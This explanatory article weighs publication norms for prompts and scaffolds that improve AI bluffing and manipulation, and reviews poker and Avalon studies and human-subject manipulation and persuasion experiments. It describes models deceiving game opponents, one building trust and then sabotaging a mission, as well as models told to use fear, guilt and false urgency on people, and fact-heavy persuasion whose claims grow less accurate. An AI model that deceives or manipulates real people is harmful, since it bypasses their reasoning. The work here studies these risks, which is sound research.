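# Publication norms for strategic-reasoning prompts that improve bluffing and manipulation

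## Strategic-reasoning prompts and the question of publishing them

A strategic-reasoning prompt is written instructions that make an AI language model work out what other agents, whether people or programs, believe, want and will do before it chooses its own move. Researchers have used such prompts to improve how models play card games, including how they bluff, and the same reasoning might help a model influence people outside games. Publication norms are a research community's expectations about what to release, when and to whom. In AI, these norms strongly favour openness, and for most work hardly anyone objects. The case for openness is less clear when a prompt might make a model better at manipulating people.

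### Models, prompts and scaffolds

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to carry out tasks with language. What it learned is stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning then adapts the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights again.

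A prompt is the input that a user or another program gives to a finished model, and it does not change the model's weights. A model asked to play a hand of cards will name a bet. If the prompt tells it to first list the cards its opponent might hold and predict what the opponent would do with each, the same model may name a different bet.

A scaffold combines prompts with ordinary code that calls the model several times and passes the output of one call to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word more broadly, for any added software that helps a model do a task, such as a calculator or a web browser. The scaffolds that matter for bluffing split a decision into steps. *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a scaffold for card games built around OpenAI's model GPT-4, with separate instructions for reading the table, studying the opponent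 and planning, and with no extra training.

Deleting a scaffold leaves the model exactly as it was before, whereas undoing a fine-tune requires a saved copy of the old weights. A scaffold is a few pages of text and code, useless without a model to run it on, but its owner can use it with next year's model as easily as with this year's. The boundary has blurred a little, since developers now train "reasoning systems" to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so these models already do some of the stepwise work that scaffolds used to prompt for.

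### Theory of mind, by way of a used van

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others "theory of mind", and strategic-reasoning prompts usually call for it at one of two levels. First-order theory of mind is a judgement about what the other side has, wants and will do. Suppose Maria wants to buy a used van from Tom. She notices a new van in his drive, concludes that he wants the old one gone, and guesses that he will take less than his asking price.

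Maria now considers what Tom believes about her. He watched her arrive by taxi with two boxes of tools, so he probably thinks she needs a van today, which would give him no reason to lower the price. To change that belief, she mentions that she is seeing another van at four o'clock. Judging what the other side believes about oneself is called second-order theory of mind.

Whether she has done anything wrong depends on whether the other van exists. If it does, she has persuaded Tom with a true and relevant fact. Persuasion, in the wide sense, covers any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, including honest argument. If there is no other van, she has deceived him, meaning she has deliberately caused a false belief.

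Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, and it doesn't require a lie. Maria might learn that Tom is frightened about a debt and, saying only true things, keep returning to the subject until he can no longer think clearly about the price. The *International AI Safety Report* defines manipulation slightly differently, as influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but someone can be fully aware of a guilt trip and still give in to it.

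A bluff is deception that the rules of a game allow. A poker player who raises on a weak hand wants the others to think it is strong, but everyone at the table has agreed to a game in which players may raise on any hand.

A model that bluffs well in a card game may not manipulate people well. Second-order reasoning would certainly be useful to a confidence trickster, so a result about bluffing is a reason to test for manipulation, but it cannot replace that test. A card player chooses among a handful of legal moves and soon finds out whether a bluff worked, while a conversation has no list of moves and often no clear result. The other person can also check a claim, ask a friend or leave. In addition, a model that bluffs readily in a card game may refuse to cheat a pensioner. Conversely, a model that plays poker badly may still be very persuasive, because a fluent and well-informed argument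 does not require guessing anyone's hidden cards.

### How AI research came to debate publication

The debate over publication is older than these prompts. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might abuse the technology. The 26 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, and the report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They noted that open sharing lets researchers build on each other's results but also strengthens the tools available to malicious actors, and they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay findings or leave them unpublished. There was a precedent in computer security, where researchers often keep quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has had time to repair it.

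Brundage and colleagues asked whether some kinds of results, for instance in digital security, should undergo a risk assessment before publication to decide how openly to share them. They immediately asked whether this would be premature, so the idea was more tentative than the proposal people often remember. They also raised the possibility of sharing some results only within a group of trusted organisations, and warned companies against citing misuse when the real motive for secrecy was competition.

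A year later, OpenAI faced the question in practice when its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, saying that people might use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion.

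Discussion began immediately, and much of it was hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. On the website fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, explaining that this side had not yet received much careful argument. The online magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The second argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how their releases might be misused.

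In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", which meant releasing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before publishing the next.

| When in 2019 | Size of the GPT-2 version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| Nine months after the announcement | 1.5 billion |

Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four outside research groups and monitored public forums for signs of abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misuse, mostly people with little technical understanding, but that there was almost no evidence of anyone acting on it. The paper acknowledges that this method would miss a capable state or a sophisticated criminal group. OpenAI also reported a Cornell University survey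 in which readers rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. This small difference made the company more inclined to release the largest version.

Meanwhile, others were replicating the work. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated people could replicate the rest. They added that they had largely failed to find out how far other groups had got with their replications. This matters because the value of withholding something depends on how soon someone else will publish it.

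A few developers followed the example. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that the company Hugging Face had held back a large conversational model, and that the makers of GROVER, a similar text generator, had at first held back its larger versions. Staged release could also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

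Between 2019 and 2021 the argument moved from one company's decision to the rules that everyone might follow. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to explain why sensible people disagreed sharply. They attributed some of the disagreement to values, but suspected that most of it came from differing beliefs about how large the risks were on each side, whether restriction would work, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon enough to make it worth practising restriction now. They also pointed out that an author decides what to release, when, and to whom, not just whether to publish. Few AI researchers had ever released everything.

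The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) drew on two workshops with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. It recommended that peer reviewers consider risks as well as scientific merit, and that requirements rise with the risk. It also welcomed a new rule at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, that every submitted paper include a statement of its broader impact. But it warned that a statement written after the fact could become a mere ethics stamp. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

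### The question, and three answers to it

Nearly all of this history concerns models. OpenAI could publish the GPT-2 paper immediately while withholding the full model, because reproducing the model from the paper took a great deal of computing and engineering. A description of a prompt, by contrast, is almost enough to reproduce it. A competent reader who learns that the instructions told the model to estimate what its opponent believed about it can write their own version. The question is therefore narrower than the one OpenAI faced. If a technique takes an afternoon to write and may improve manipulation, does withholding any part of it prevent enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks?

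A paper on a prompt that improves bluffing or manipulation may include the general idea, the exact wording, the code, the records of what the model wrote, and perhaps a version tuned to a particular kind of target. An author can release some of these and withhold others. The case for withholding a part depends on its marginal risk, which is the expected harm that releasing it adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already make possible. Withholding also deprives everyone who would have put the missing details to good use, including people who want to check the result or build a defence against it.

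One answer is to publish everything. Supporters mainly argue that restriction doesn't work when others can easily reach the same result, so withholding mostly burdens honest researchers. They often add that secrecy is itself dangerous because it concentrates knowledge in a few wealthy laboratories. Guo and colleagues took the open approach with their card-playing agent and promised to release all the prompts and code.

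Others would publish the finding but withhold the parts that make it easiest to use, either permanently or until defenders have caught up. Withholding them can help even if secrecy is imperfect. A delay can give defenders time to prepare, as when software makers fix a flaw before it is disclosed, and a missing piece may stop people who lack the skill or patience to supply it. Solaiman and colleagues expected their own staged release to mainly affect actors of low or moderate ability.

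The remaining answer is to assess each case individually rather than apply a general rule, because the balance of harm and benefit depends on what the technique does and who could use it. Google had adopted such a policy by 2019. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the company generally sought to share its research, but first reviewed the potential for abuse and considered the scale of benefit relative to the downside, how unusual the work was, and how the harm could be reduced. A case-by-case policy does not determine who makes the assessment, and an author with a paper to publish has a stake in the result.

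## Measuring how much a prompt improves bluffing in games

Whoever makes that assessment first needs to know the prompt's uplift, which is how much it improves on what the user could do without it. To measure uplift, a researcher has the same model play the same game with and without the prompt. Card games suit this test because they have a score and few legal moves, and the researcher can look at the hidden cards afterwards to see which raises were bluffs. Guo and colleagues ran this comparison for Suspicion-Agent, their GPT-4 scaffold. Their paper gives enough detail to show how such a scaffold works and that 100 games can establish little about it.

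### How Suspicion-Agent chooses a bet

Most of their numbers come from Leduc Hold'em, a very small version of poker played with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card is dealt face up and they bet again. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins, and if nobody has a match, the higher card wins. The winner of a game gains between 1 and 14 chips.

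The scaffold divides a decision into six steps. Guo and colleagues compared three versions, which differ in the steps they include.

| Step | What GPT-4 does | No theory of mind | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation interpreter | Turns the game software's numbers into sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review of past games | Explains earlier wins and losses and suggests changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
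| Opponent-pattern analysis | Describes how the opponent tends to play each card | No | Yes | Yes, plus how the opponent reads the agent's play |
| Card prediction | Gives a probability for each card the opponent may hold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Lists possible moves and the reasoning for each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Estimates the chips each plan would win or lose, and picks one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

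One GPT-4 call handled both the review and the pattern analysis to shorten the running time, and another combined planning and evaluation to save money. Even so, a game cost nearly a dollar and took several minutes.

Earlier programs produced second-order reasoning by calling their first-order routine repeatedly. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that they could produce it by adding a few sentences to the pattern-analysis prompt, without changing the card-prediction prompt. These sentences are the part of the scaffold that matters most for bluffing. They instruct the agent to work out when the opponent reacts to its bets and when he simply plays his own cards, and then what the opponent, who sees only the bets, would conclude about how the agent plays.

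In one of the paper's transcripts, the agent holds a Jack, the lowest card, and the opponent has just called rather than raised. GPT-4 estimates a 70% chance that the opponent also holds a Jack, 20% for a Queen and 10% for a King. It reasons that a raise would make the opponent think the agent has a King, and that an opponent with a Jack would fold 80% of the time. It estimates that raising would gain 0.36 chips and checking (staying in without betting) would lose 1.44, so it raises.

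Guo and colleagues list calculation among GPT-4's weaknesses. GPT-4 had also estimated that an opponent with a Queen would fold 40% of the time, but it left those folds out of its calculation. Including them would have brought the value of the raise to 0.84 chips. In a first-order transcript, it valued a raise at −15.6 chips when its own figures give about −11.3. Neither error changed the move it chose.

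The planning prompt also reminds the model that it may speak or stay silent to confuse its opponent. The scaffold therefore both asks the model to reason about beliefs and encourages it to mislead, so researchers who test only the whole scaffold cannot tell which of the two produced a bluff.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and a player with a worthless hand bets 2. If the opponent folds, the player wins the 4 chips. If the opponent calls, the player loses the 2. Writing *p* for the probability of a fold, the average result is

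4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2 chips.

The bluff breaks even when the opponent folds a third of the time. It earns 1 chip on average if the opponent folds half the time, and loses 2 chips every time if the opponent never folds.

The value of a bluff therefore depends on *p*, which the three versions of Suspicion-Agent treat differently. The version without theory of mind assumes that all the opponent's moves are equally likely. With first-order reasoning, the agent estimates *p* from the opponent's habits and probable cards, for example by noticing that he folds his Jacks. With second-order reasoning, the agent also considers how its own play can change *p*. An opponent will fold more often if he has only seen the agent raise with a King, and less often if he has just caught it bluffing.

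### The results over 100 games

Guo and colleagues tested the three versions against two conventional programs. CFR+ calculates a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this one is a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. DMC (Deep Monte Carlo) learns by playing against itself. Over 100 games, the agent without theory of mind lost 89 chips to CFR+ and 72 to DMC. With first-order reasoning, it lost 26 to DMC and did better against CFR+ than the basic version did. With second-order reasoning, it lost 22 to CFR+ and won 24 from DMC.

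The style of play changed too. Without theory of mind, GPT-4 mostly checked and called, which gave opponents no reason to fold. The first-order version raised more often but also folded more than the other two, and DMC, which often raises with its weakest hand, could exploit that. The second-order version raised most often, including with weak hands when DMC had just checked.

The paper gives no margins of error, but a rough estimate can help show whether these differences are larger than luck would produce. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 4 chips, which is plausible when games move between 1 and 14 chips, the total over 100 independent games has a standard error of 4 × √100 = 40 chips. The difference between two such totals then has a standard error of about 57 chips.

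The second-order version did 67 chips better than the basic one against CFR+, or 1.2 standard errors, and 96 chips better against DMC, or 1.7. Researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. Adding the two gains gives 163 chips with a standard error of 80, which is just over 2 standard errors. But that calculation assumes the games were independent, and the agent reviewed all its earlier games against the same opponent before each new one, so an early misreading could affect every later game. Because a series of 100 games is therefore in some ways a single trial, the gains are only suggestive.

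Other results in the paper show how noisy these measurements are. The agent normally saw its opponent's card after each game. When Guo and colleagues withheld that information, the agent's result fell from −22 to −42 against CFR+ but rose from +24 to +51 against DMC. They explain that the agent bluffed less when it knew less, which lost it chips against CFR+ and saved it chips against DMC. They may be right, but chance alone could easily produce changes of this size.

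In another, better-controlled test, Suspicion-Agent played 50 games and then played the same cards again from the other seat, which removes much of the luck of the deal. In total, it lost 15 chips to CFR+ and won 47 from DMC. The test covered only the full scaffold, so it measures how well Suspicion-Agent plays but not how much the second-order passage adds.

In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 with the scaffold averaged +47 chips against four programs, more than any of the conventional methods. It scored +142 against NFSP, +45 against DQN, +24 against DMC and −22 against CFR+. According to the paper's own analysis of their play, NFSP and DQN never folded, so no bluff could have made them fold. Those two programs supplied 187 of the net 189 chips, so most of the success must have come from something other than bluffing, perhaps from calling sensibly and betting good hands for what they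 were worth. The agent tried to push CFR+ into folding more often than any other program, and it lost to CFR+.

Začiragić (2025) observes in *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* that most work on poker reports measures such as win rates and overlooks bluffing. To look for bluffs directly, he logged every action and game variable while two conventional programs played each other. Guo and colleagues report how often their agent raised, but a high raise rate can come from bluffing or from good cards. Only a count of raises on losing hands would distinguish the two.

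The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. With the same scaffold, GPT-3.5 lost on average. The paper reports an average of −55, although the four results it lists average −68.5. Guo and colleagues concluded that only GPT-4 could play the game well, but results in their appendix cast doubt on this. Of the several small, openly available models they ran with the scaffold, Phi-3-medium averaged about +40 and outscored GPT-4 against three of the four programs, while Llama 3 8B averaged −44. They didn't run any of these small models without the scaffold, so the table doesn't show whether Phi-3-medium gained from the prompt or was already good at Leduc Hold'em.

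### Two other ways to prompt for beliefs

Suspicion-Agent applies second-order reasoning to betting, and *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang et al., 2023) applies it to speech. Avalon is a game of hidden loyalties in which, in the five-player version, three good players try to complete three of five missions. Two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage the missions without being found out. Much of the game is talk, because the players argue about whom to send on each mission.

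Their method, recursive contemplation or ReCon, has two stages. The model first considers what each of the other players might be thinking and drafts its private thoughts and a speech. It then considers how the others would take that speech and revises both drafts before speaking. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to help good players see through lies, but an evil player can use the revision to remove whatever would give it away. In their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), the drafting stages and the changes of perspective each contributed. But part of that evidence is GPT-4's ratings of the speeches, and GPT-4 can find a speech persuasive even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

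K-Level Reasoning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate model calls, whereas Suspicion-Agent uses one longer prompt. In a fresh session, the model plays an opponent, with only the information that opponent has seen, and predicts a move. It then returns to its own position and responds to the prediction. For more depth, the simulated opponent predicts its own opponents' moves in the same way. The most useful comparison was with a plain instruction to predict the others' moves before choosing, all in one session. K-Level Reasoning did better, so how the model makes its prediction seems to matter, not just whether it makes one.

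The main games in that paper were a number-guessing contest and an auction for scarce resources. Players in both gain by anticipating each other but have little opportunity to deceive. *SOM* (2026), which proposes an alternative based on causal models, objects that methods of this kind often leave the model's reasoning hard to follow or control. This also makes it difficult to measure which step produced any improvement.

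### Whether newer models still need the prompt

All three scaffolds date from 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models became common. Many of these newer models let the user set the amount of reasoning. If they already reason about an opponent's beliefs, a scaffold that prompts them to do so may add nothing, and withholding it would achieve little.

Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning effort affects how it deceives other players. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon and varied the model's reasoning effort in 18 of them. Decisions took an average of 7.5 seconds at low effort and 107 seconds at high effort. Ellawela looked for games in which an evil player gained the others' trust by helping an early mission succeed, then sabotaged a later one. This happened in 9 of the 12 games at medium or high effort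 and in none of the 6 at low effort. It also happened in 27 of the other 76 five-player games, all of which were at low effort.

The sample is small, and the tactic did not become steadily more common as effort increased. It appeared in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high. Some of the 76 comparison games also differed in other ways, such as whether players remembered earlier games. Still, the change is large, and it required only a setting that any customer can adjust.

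Ellawela's agents also showed second-order reasoning in their conversation. In the 35th game of a series, one warned that relying on a player's past behaviour could be a trap if that player was evil this time. This was not entirely unprompted, because the program required every agent to write observations about the others after each game, much as Suspicion-Agent's review does, and fed those notes into the next game. But Ellawela's description includes no instruction for the evil players to build trust first.

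*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) offers a more general version of the finding. It tests models on games designed so that each depth of reasoning about others leads to a different move. Models that reached greater depth also wrote more often about what other players believed, and answers that included such reasoning were more accurate. These are correlations, and they may arise simply because better models do more of everything that looks like careful thought.

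Other results make it less certain that thinking about opponents is what wins games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) used a language model to grade the reasoning behind 9,778 moves on how far it modelled the opponent, how it handled private information, and how far ahead it planned. Careful handling of private information and long planning were each associated with better results in games that called for them, but modelling the opponent showed no such link. In a separate test on 20 games, some players received the opponent's strategy in writing, and the researchers found no evidence that this helped strong models more or less than weak ones.

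Deceptive talk may not help much either. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill their crewmates while the crew tries to finish its tasks and vote the impostors out. Of the statements they classed as deceptive, 91% were equivocation, meaning vague or evasive answers, and 2% were outright falsehoods. No type of deception predicted who won. The number of impostors and whether the crew voted anyone out mattered far more.

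Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, but longer games would also tend to contain more of both. Their result is weak evidence about current reasoning models, because every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an older model without built-in reasoning. They also didn't test the players with a strategic scaffold. A scaffold might have made Llama 3.2's deception more effective, or the game might give players few chances to change the outcome through clever talk.

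*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports the closest test on a newer model. It uses a repeated form of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two places in each of 50 rounds. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The opponents were programs with known rules for learning and for forming beliefs, so Xie and colleagues could check what the opponent believed at each moment.

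The model played 20 matches in each of two conditions against a program that models how other players learn. In one condition it gave only its move, and in the other it first followed a small first-order scaffold, writing down its estimate of the opponent's strategy, a prediction of the opponent's next move and the best reply.

| Model and role | Change with the scaffold, points per match | 95% confidence interval |
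|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, hider | +9.0 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4, seeker | +1.7 | −1.2 to 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, hider | −1.0 | −6.9 to 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, seeker | +2.1 | −1.0 to 5.4 |

With the scaffold, GPT-5.4 succeeded as hider in about four or five more rounds out of 50, but the other three changes could be due to chance. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, dropped 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider when it used the scaffold against a simple program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. Xie and colleagues caution that those runs also differed in prompt and budget, and that one instruction to the hider was ambiguous. Even so, the result suggests that a scaffold that helps one model may not help others.

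In further experiments on second-order beliefs, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to report what the opponent believed GPT-5.4 would do next, which is also the question in Suspicion-Agent's extra passage. The reports were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, and asking for them did not clearly improve the model's predictions of what the opponent would do. When the researchers gave the model the correct belief instead, it chose the best available action in 96% of cases, up from 67%, although this result comes from only 54 decisions in six matches.

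GPT-5.4 could evidently use a correct second-order belief but had trouble working one out, and a prompt that asks for such a belief cannot supply the correct one. If the same holds in poker, a second-order scaffold might make a model bluff more often without making it much better at choosing when to bluff. That would fit Suspicion-Agent's higher raise rate and uncertain winnings. However, hide-and-seek against a program is very different from poker, and in this version the player doesn't talk and has no weak hand to disguise.

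More thinking time did not help consistently in hide-and-seek either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made correct moves as hider 48%, 47% and 48% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This contrasts with Ellawela's finding, but Ellawela counted uses of a deceptive tactic, while Xie and colleagues counted points.

These scaffolds may not be obsolete. GPT-5.1 carried out a patient deception without being told to, but GPT-5.4 still did better in one role when told to write out its view of the opponent. None of these studies compares a current reasoning model with and without a second-order scaffold in a game that rewards bluffing. An author deciding whether to publish such a scaffold would need that comparison.

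### A procedure for authors

An author can run the comparison with ordinary access to a few models.

1. Play the same model with the scaffold and without it, and give both versions the same rules, memory and thinking budget. Then add controls that separate the possible causes. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), a study of a word-matching game, has a useful design with three prompts: one asks for an answer, another for step-by-step thought, and another for step-by-step thought about what each player knows of the other. For a bluffing study it is worth adding a prompt that merely says bluffing is allowed. If that does as well as the full scaffold, the reasoning about beliefs has added nothing. The plain prompts also deserve some effort, because Guo and colleagues found GPT-4's output very sensitive to wording and developed several templates to improve it.

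2. Decide on the number of games in advance. With a spread of 4 chips a game, an author who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as Suspicion-Agent's against CFR+ needs about 560 games for each version. At Guo and colleagues' price, both versions together would cost around $1,100. Replaying the same cards from both seats reduces the number. If the agent learns from one game to the next, the author should repeat whole series from a blank memory and calculate the margin of error across series.

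3. Use several models, including at least one current reasoning model at more than one effort setting. A gain that appears only on an old model, or disappears when the user turns up the effort, is a poor reason for secrecy.

4. Measure deception separately from winning. In poker this means counting how often the model raises on a hand that is probably losing, how often the opponent then folds, and how many chips those hands earn. At least some opponents must be capable of folding. For games with conversation, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes one called Strategic Claim, in which a player makes claims that affect the payoffs and the other player can challenge them, so false claims carry a risk. If a language model labels the deceptive statements, people should check a sample, as Milkowski and Weninger did with 50 statements. Their classifier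 agreed with the human coders 86% of the time, and the coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

5. Publish the result for every model and opponent, including those where the scaffold made no difference or did harm. An average can hide the case that matters. A prompt that raises the number of successful bluffs but leaves the score unchanged would look harmless in a table of winnings, and it is the one that most needs a further test on people.

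## Measuring whether prompts make models manipulate people more effectively

A test on people can measure a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate, which researchers count in the transcripts. Efficacy is how often its attempts change what people believe or do, which researchers measure by comparing people's answers and choices. A model that tries to frighten someone in every message but only annoys them has high propensity and low efficacy.

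As with the card games, researchers have to compare the same model under different prompts, but here they must also assign people to the prompts at random. Two large studies did this. One used a prompt that called for manipulation, and the other compared several styles of persuasion.

### A prompt that calls for manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden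 goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign, invest in a fund or try a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, as the researchers explained at the end.

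To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model as a judge to check replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming or maligning a group of outsiders. They did this only for the conversations about public policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases. Still, the same judge rated both groups, and its mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

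To measure efficacy, the researchers separated people by their starting opinion. Someone who leaned towards the model's side had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. Someone who began on the other side had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint. Both measures include shifts that followed an honest argument.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the manipulative model and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

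| Topic and outcome | Told to use manipulative tactics: odds ratio against cards (95% interval) | Told not to deceive: odds ratio against cards (95% interval) | Significant difference between the two AI groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | No |
| Public policy, flipped | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | Yes |
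| Finance, flipped | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | No |
| Health, strengthened | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | Yes |
| Health, flipped | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | Yes |

In public policy, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but did not clearly change more minds. The two AI groups also did not differ significantly in signing petitions or giving money on any of the three topics.

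The exceptions are in finance and health. In finance, 49% of those who already leaned towards the model's position strengthened their belief when the model had manipulative instructions, compared with 42% when it did not. In health, 55% of those who initially leaned the other way changed their preference, compared with 41%. But the health result may be due more to a weak comparison than to successful manipulation, because the model told not to deceive did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences and did worse at strengthening them. Participants also found it less knowledgeable than the manipulative version (2.8 out of 5, against 3.3) and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. The manipulative prompt may just have made it livelier.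 Nobody counted the tactics in the health conversations, so we can't tell whether this explanation is right.

The manipulative prompt may also have had an effect in public policy. Among people who began on the other side, about 49% changed their minds after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 46% after talking to the other one. The margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a small decrease to an increase of more than 9 points. Across the three topics and four outcomes, the manipulative model did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by very little, and tied in the other. Because the same people contributed to several of these outcomes, this is much weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, but it fits a small advantage better than none.

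Some tactics may have made the model less persuasive. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. Fear and guilt were among the tactics it used most. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. But if the tactics themselves were responsible, a prompt that called for all eight would combine effective tactics with counterproductive ones, which would help explain why a large rise in propensity brought so little extra efficacy.

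The study can't separate the effect of telling a model to manipulate from the effect of removing the instruction not to deceive, because the two AI groups differed in both. Ethics also limited how aggressive the prompt could be. With simulated participants, Akbulut and colleagues were free to use harsher instructions, and the manipulative model used at least one tactic in 64.5% of its replies. They attribute the higher rate mainly to differences in how simulated and real participants behave. A real fraudster could write any instructions and would choose his targets, whereas the human participants were paid volunteers with little to lose.

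### A prompt that calls for facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts on a larger scale. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade them of a given position in up to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *Science* published the paper later in 2025, but the figures below come from the July preprint.

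In each conversation the model received one of eight prompts at random. The plain one just told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

- present facts and evidence
- tell stories
- show that other people agreed with the position
- draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing
- connect the position to the person's moral values, known as moral reframing
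- use the rhetorical methods of parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all these strategies

The prompt that called for facts moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points, which is 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.34. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt, even though both have worked well for human persuaders.

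The facts prompt probably worked best because it led models to make more checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the facts prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Comparing the prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few prompts to compare.

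With the facts prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A language model with web search did most of the checking, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. In one group, the researchers told the open model Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive (its score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points). This is a weak test, because the instruction hardly changed how much the model fabricated. But across all the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

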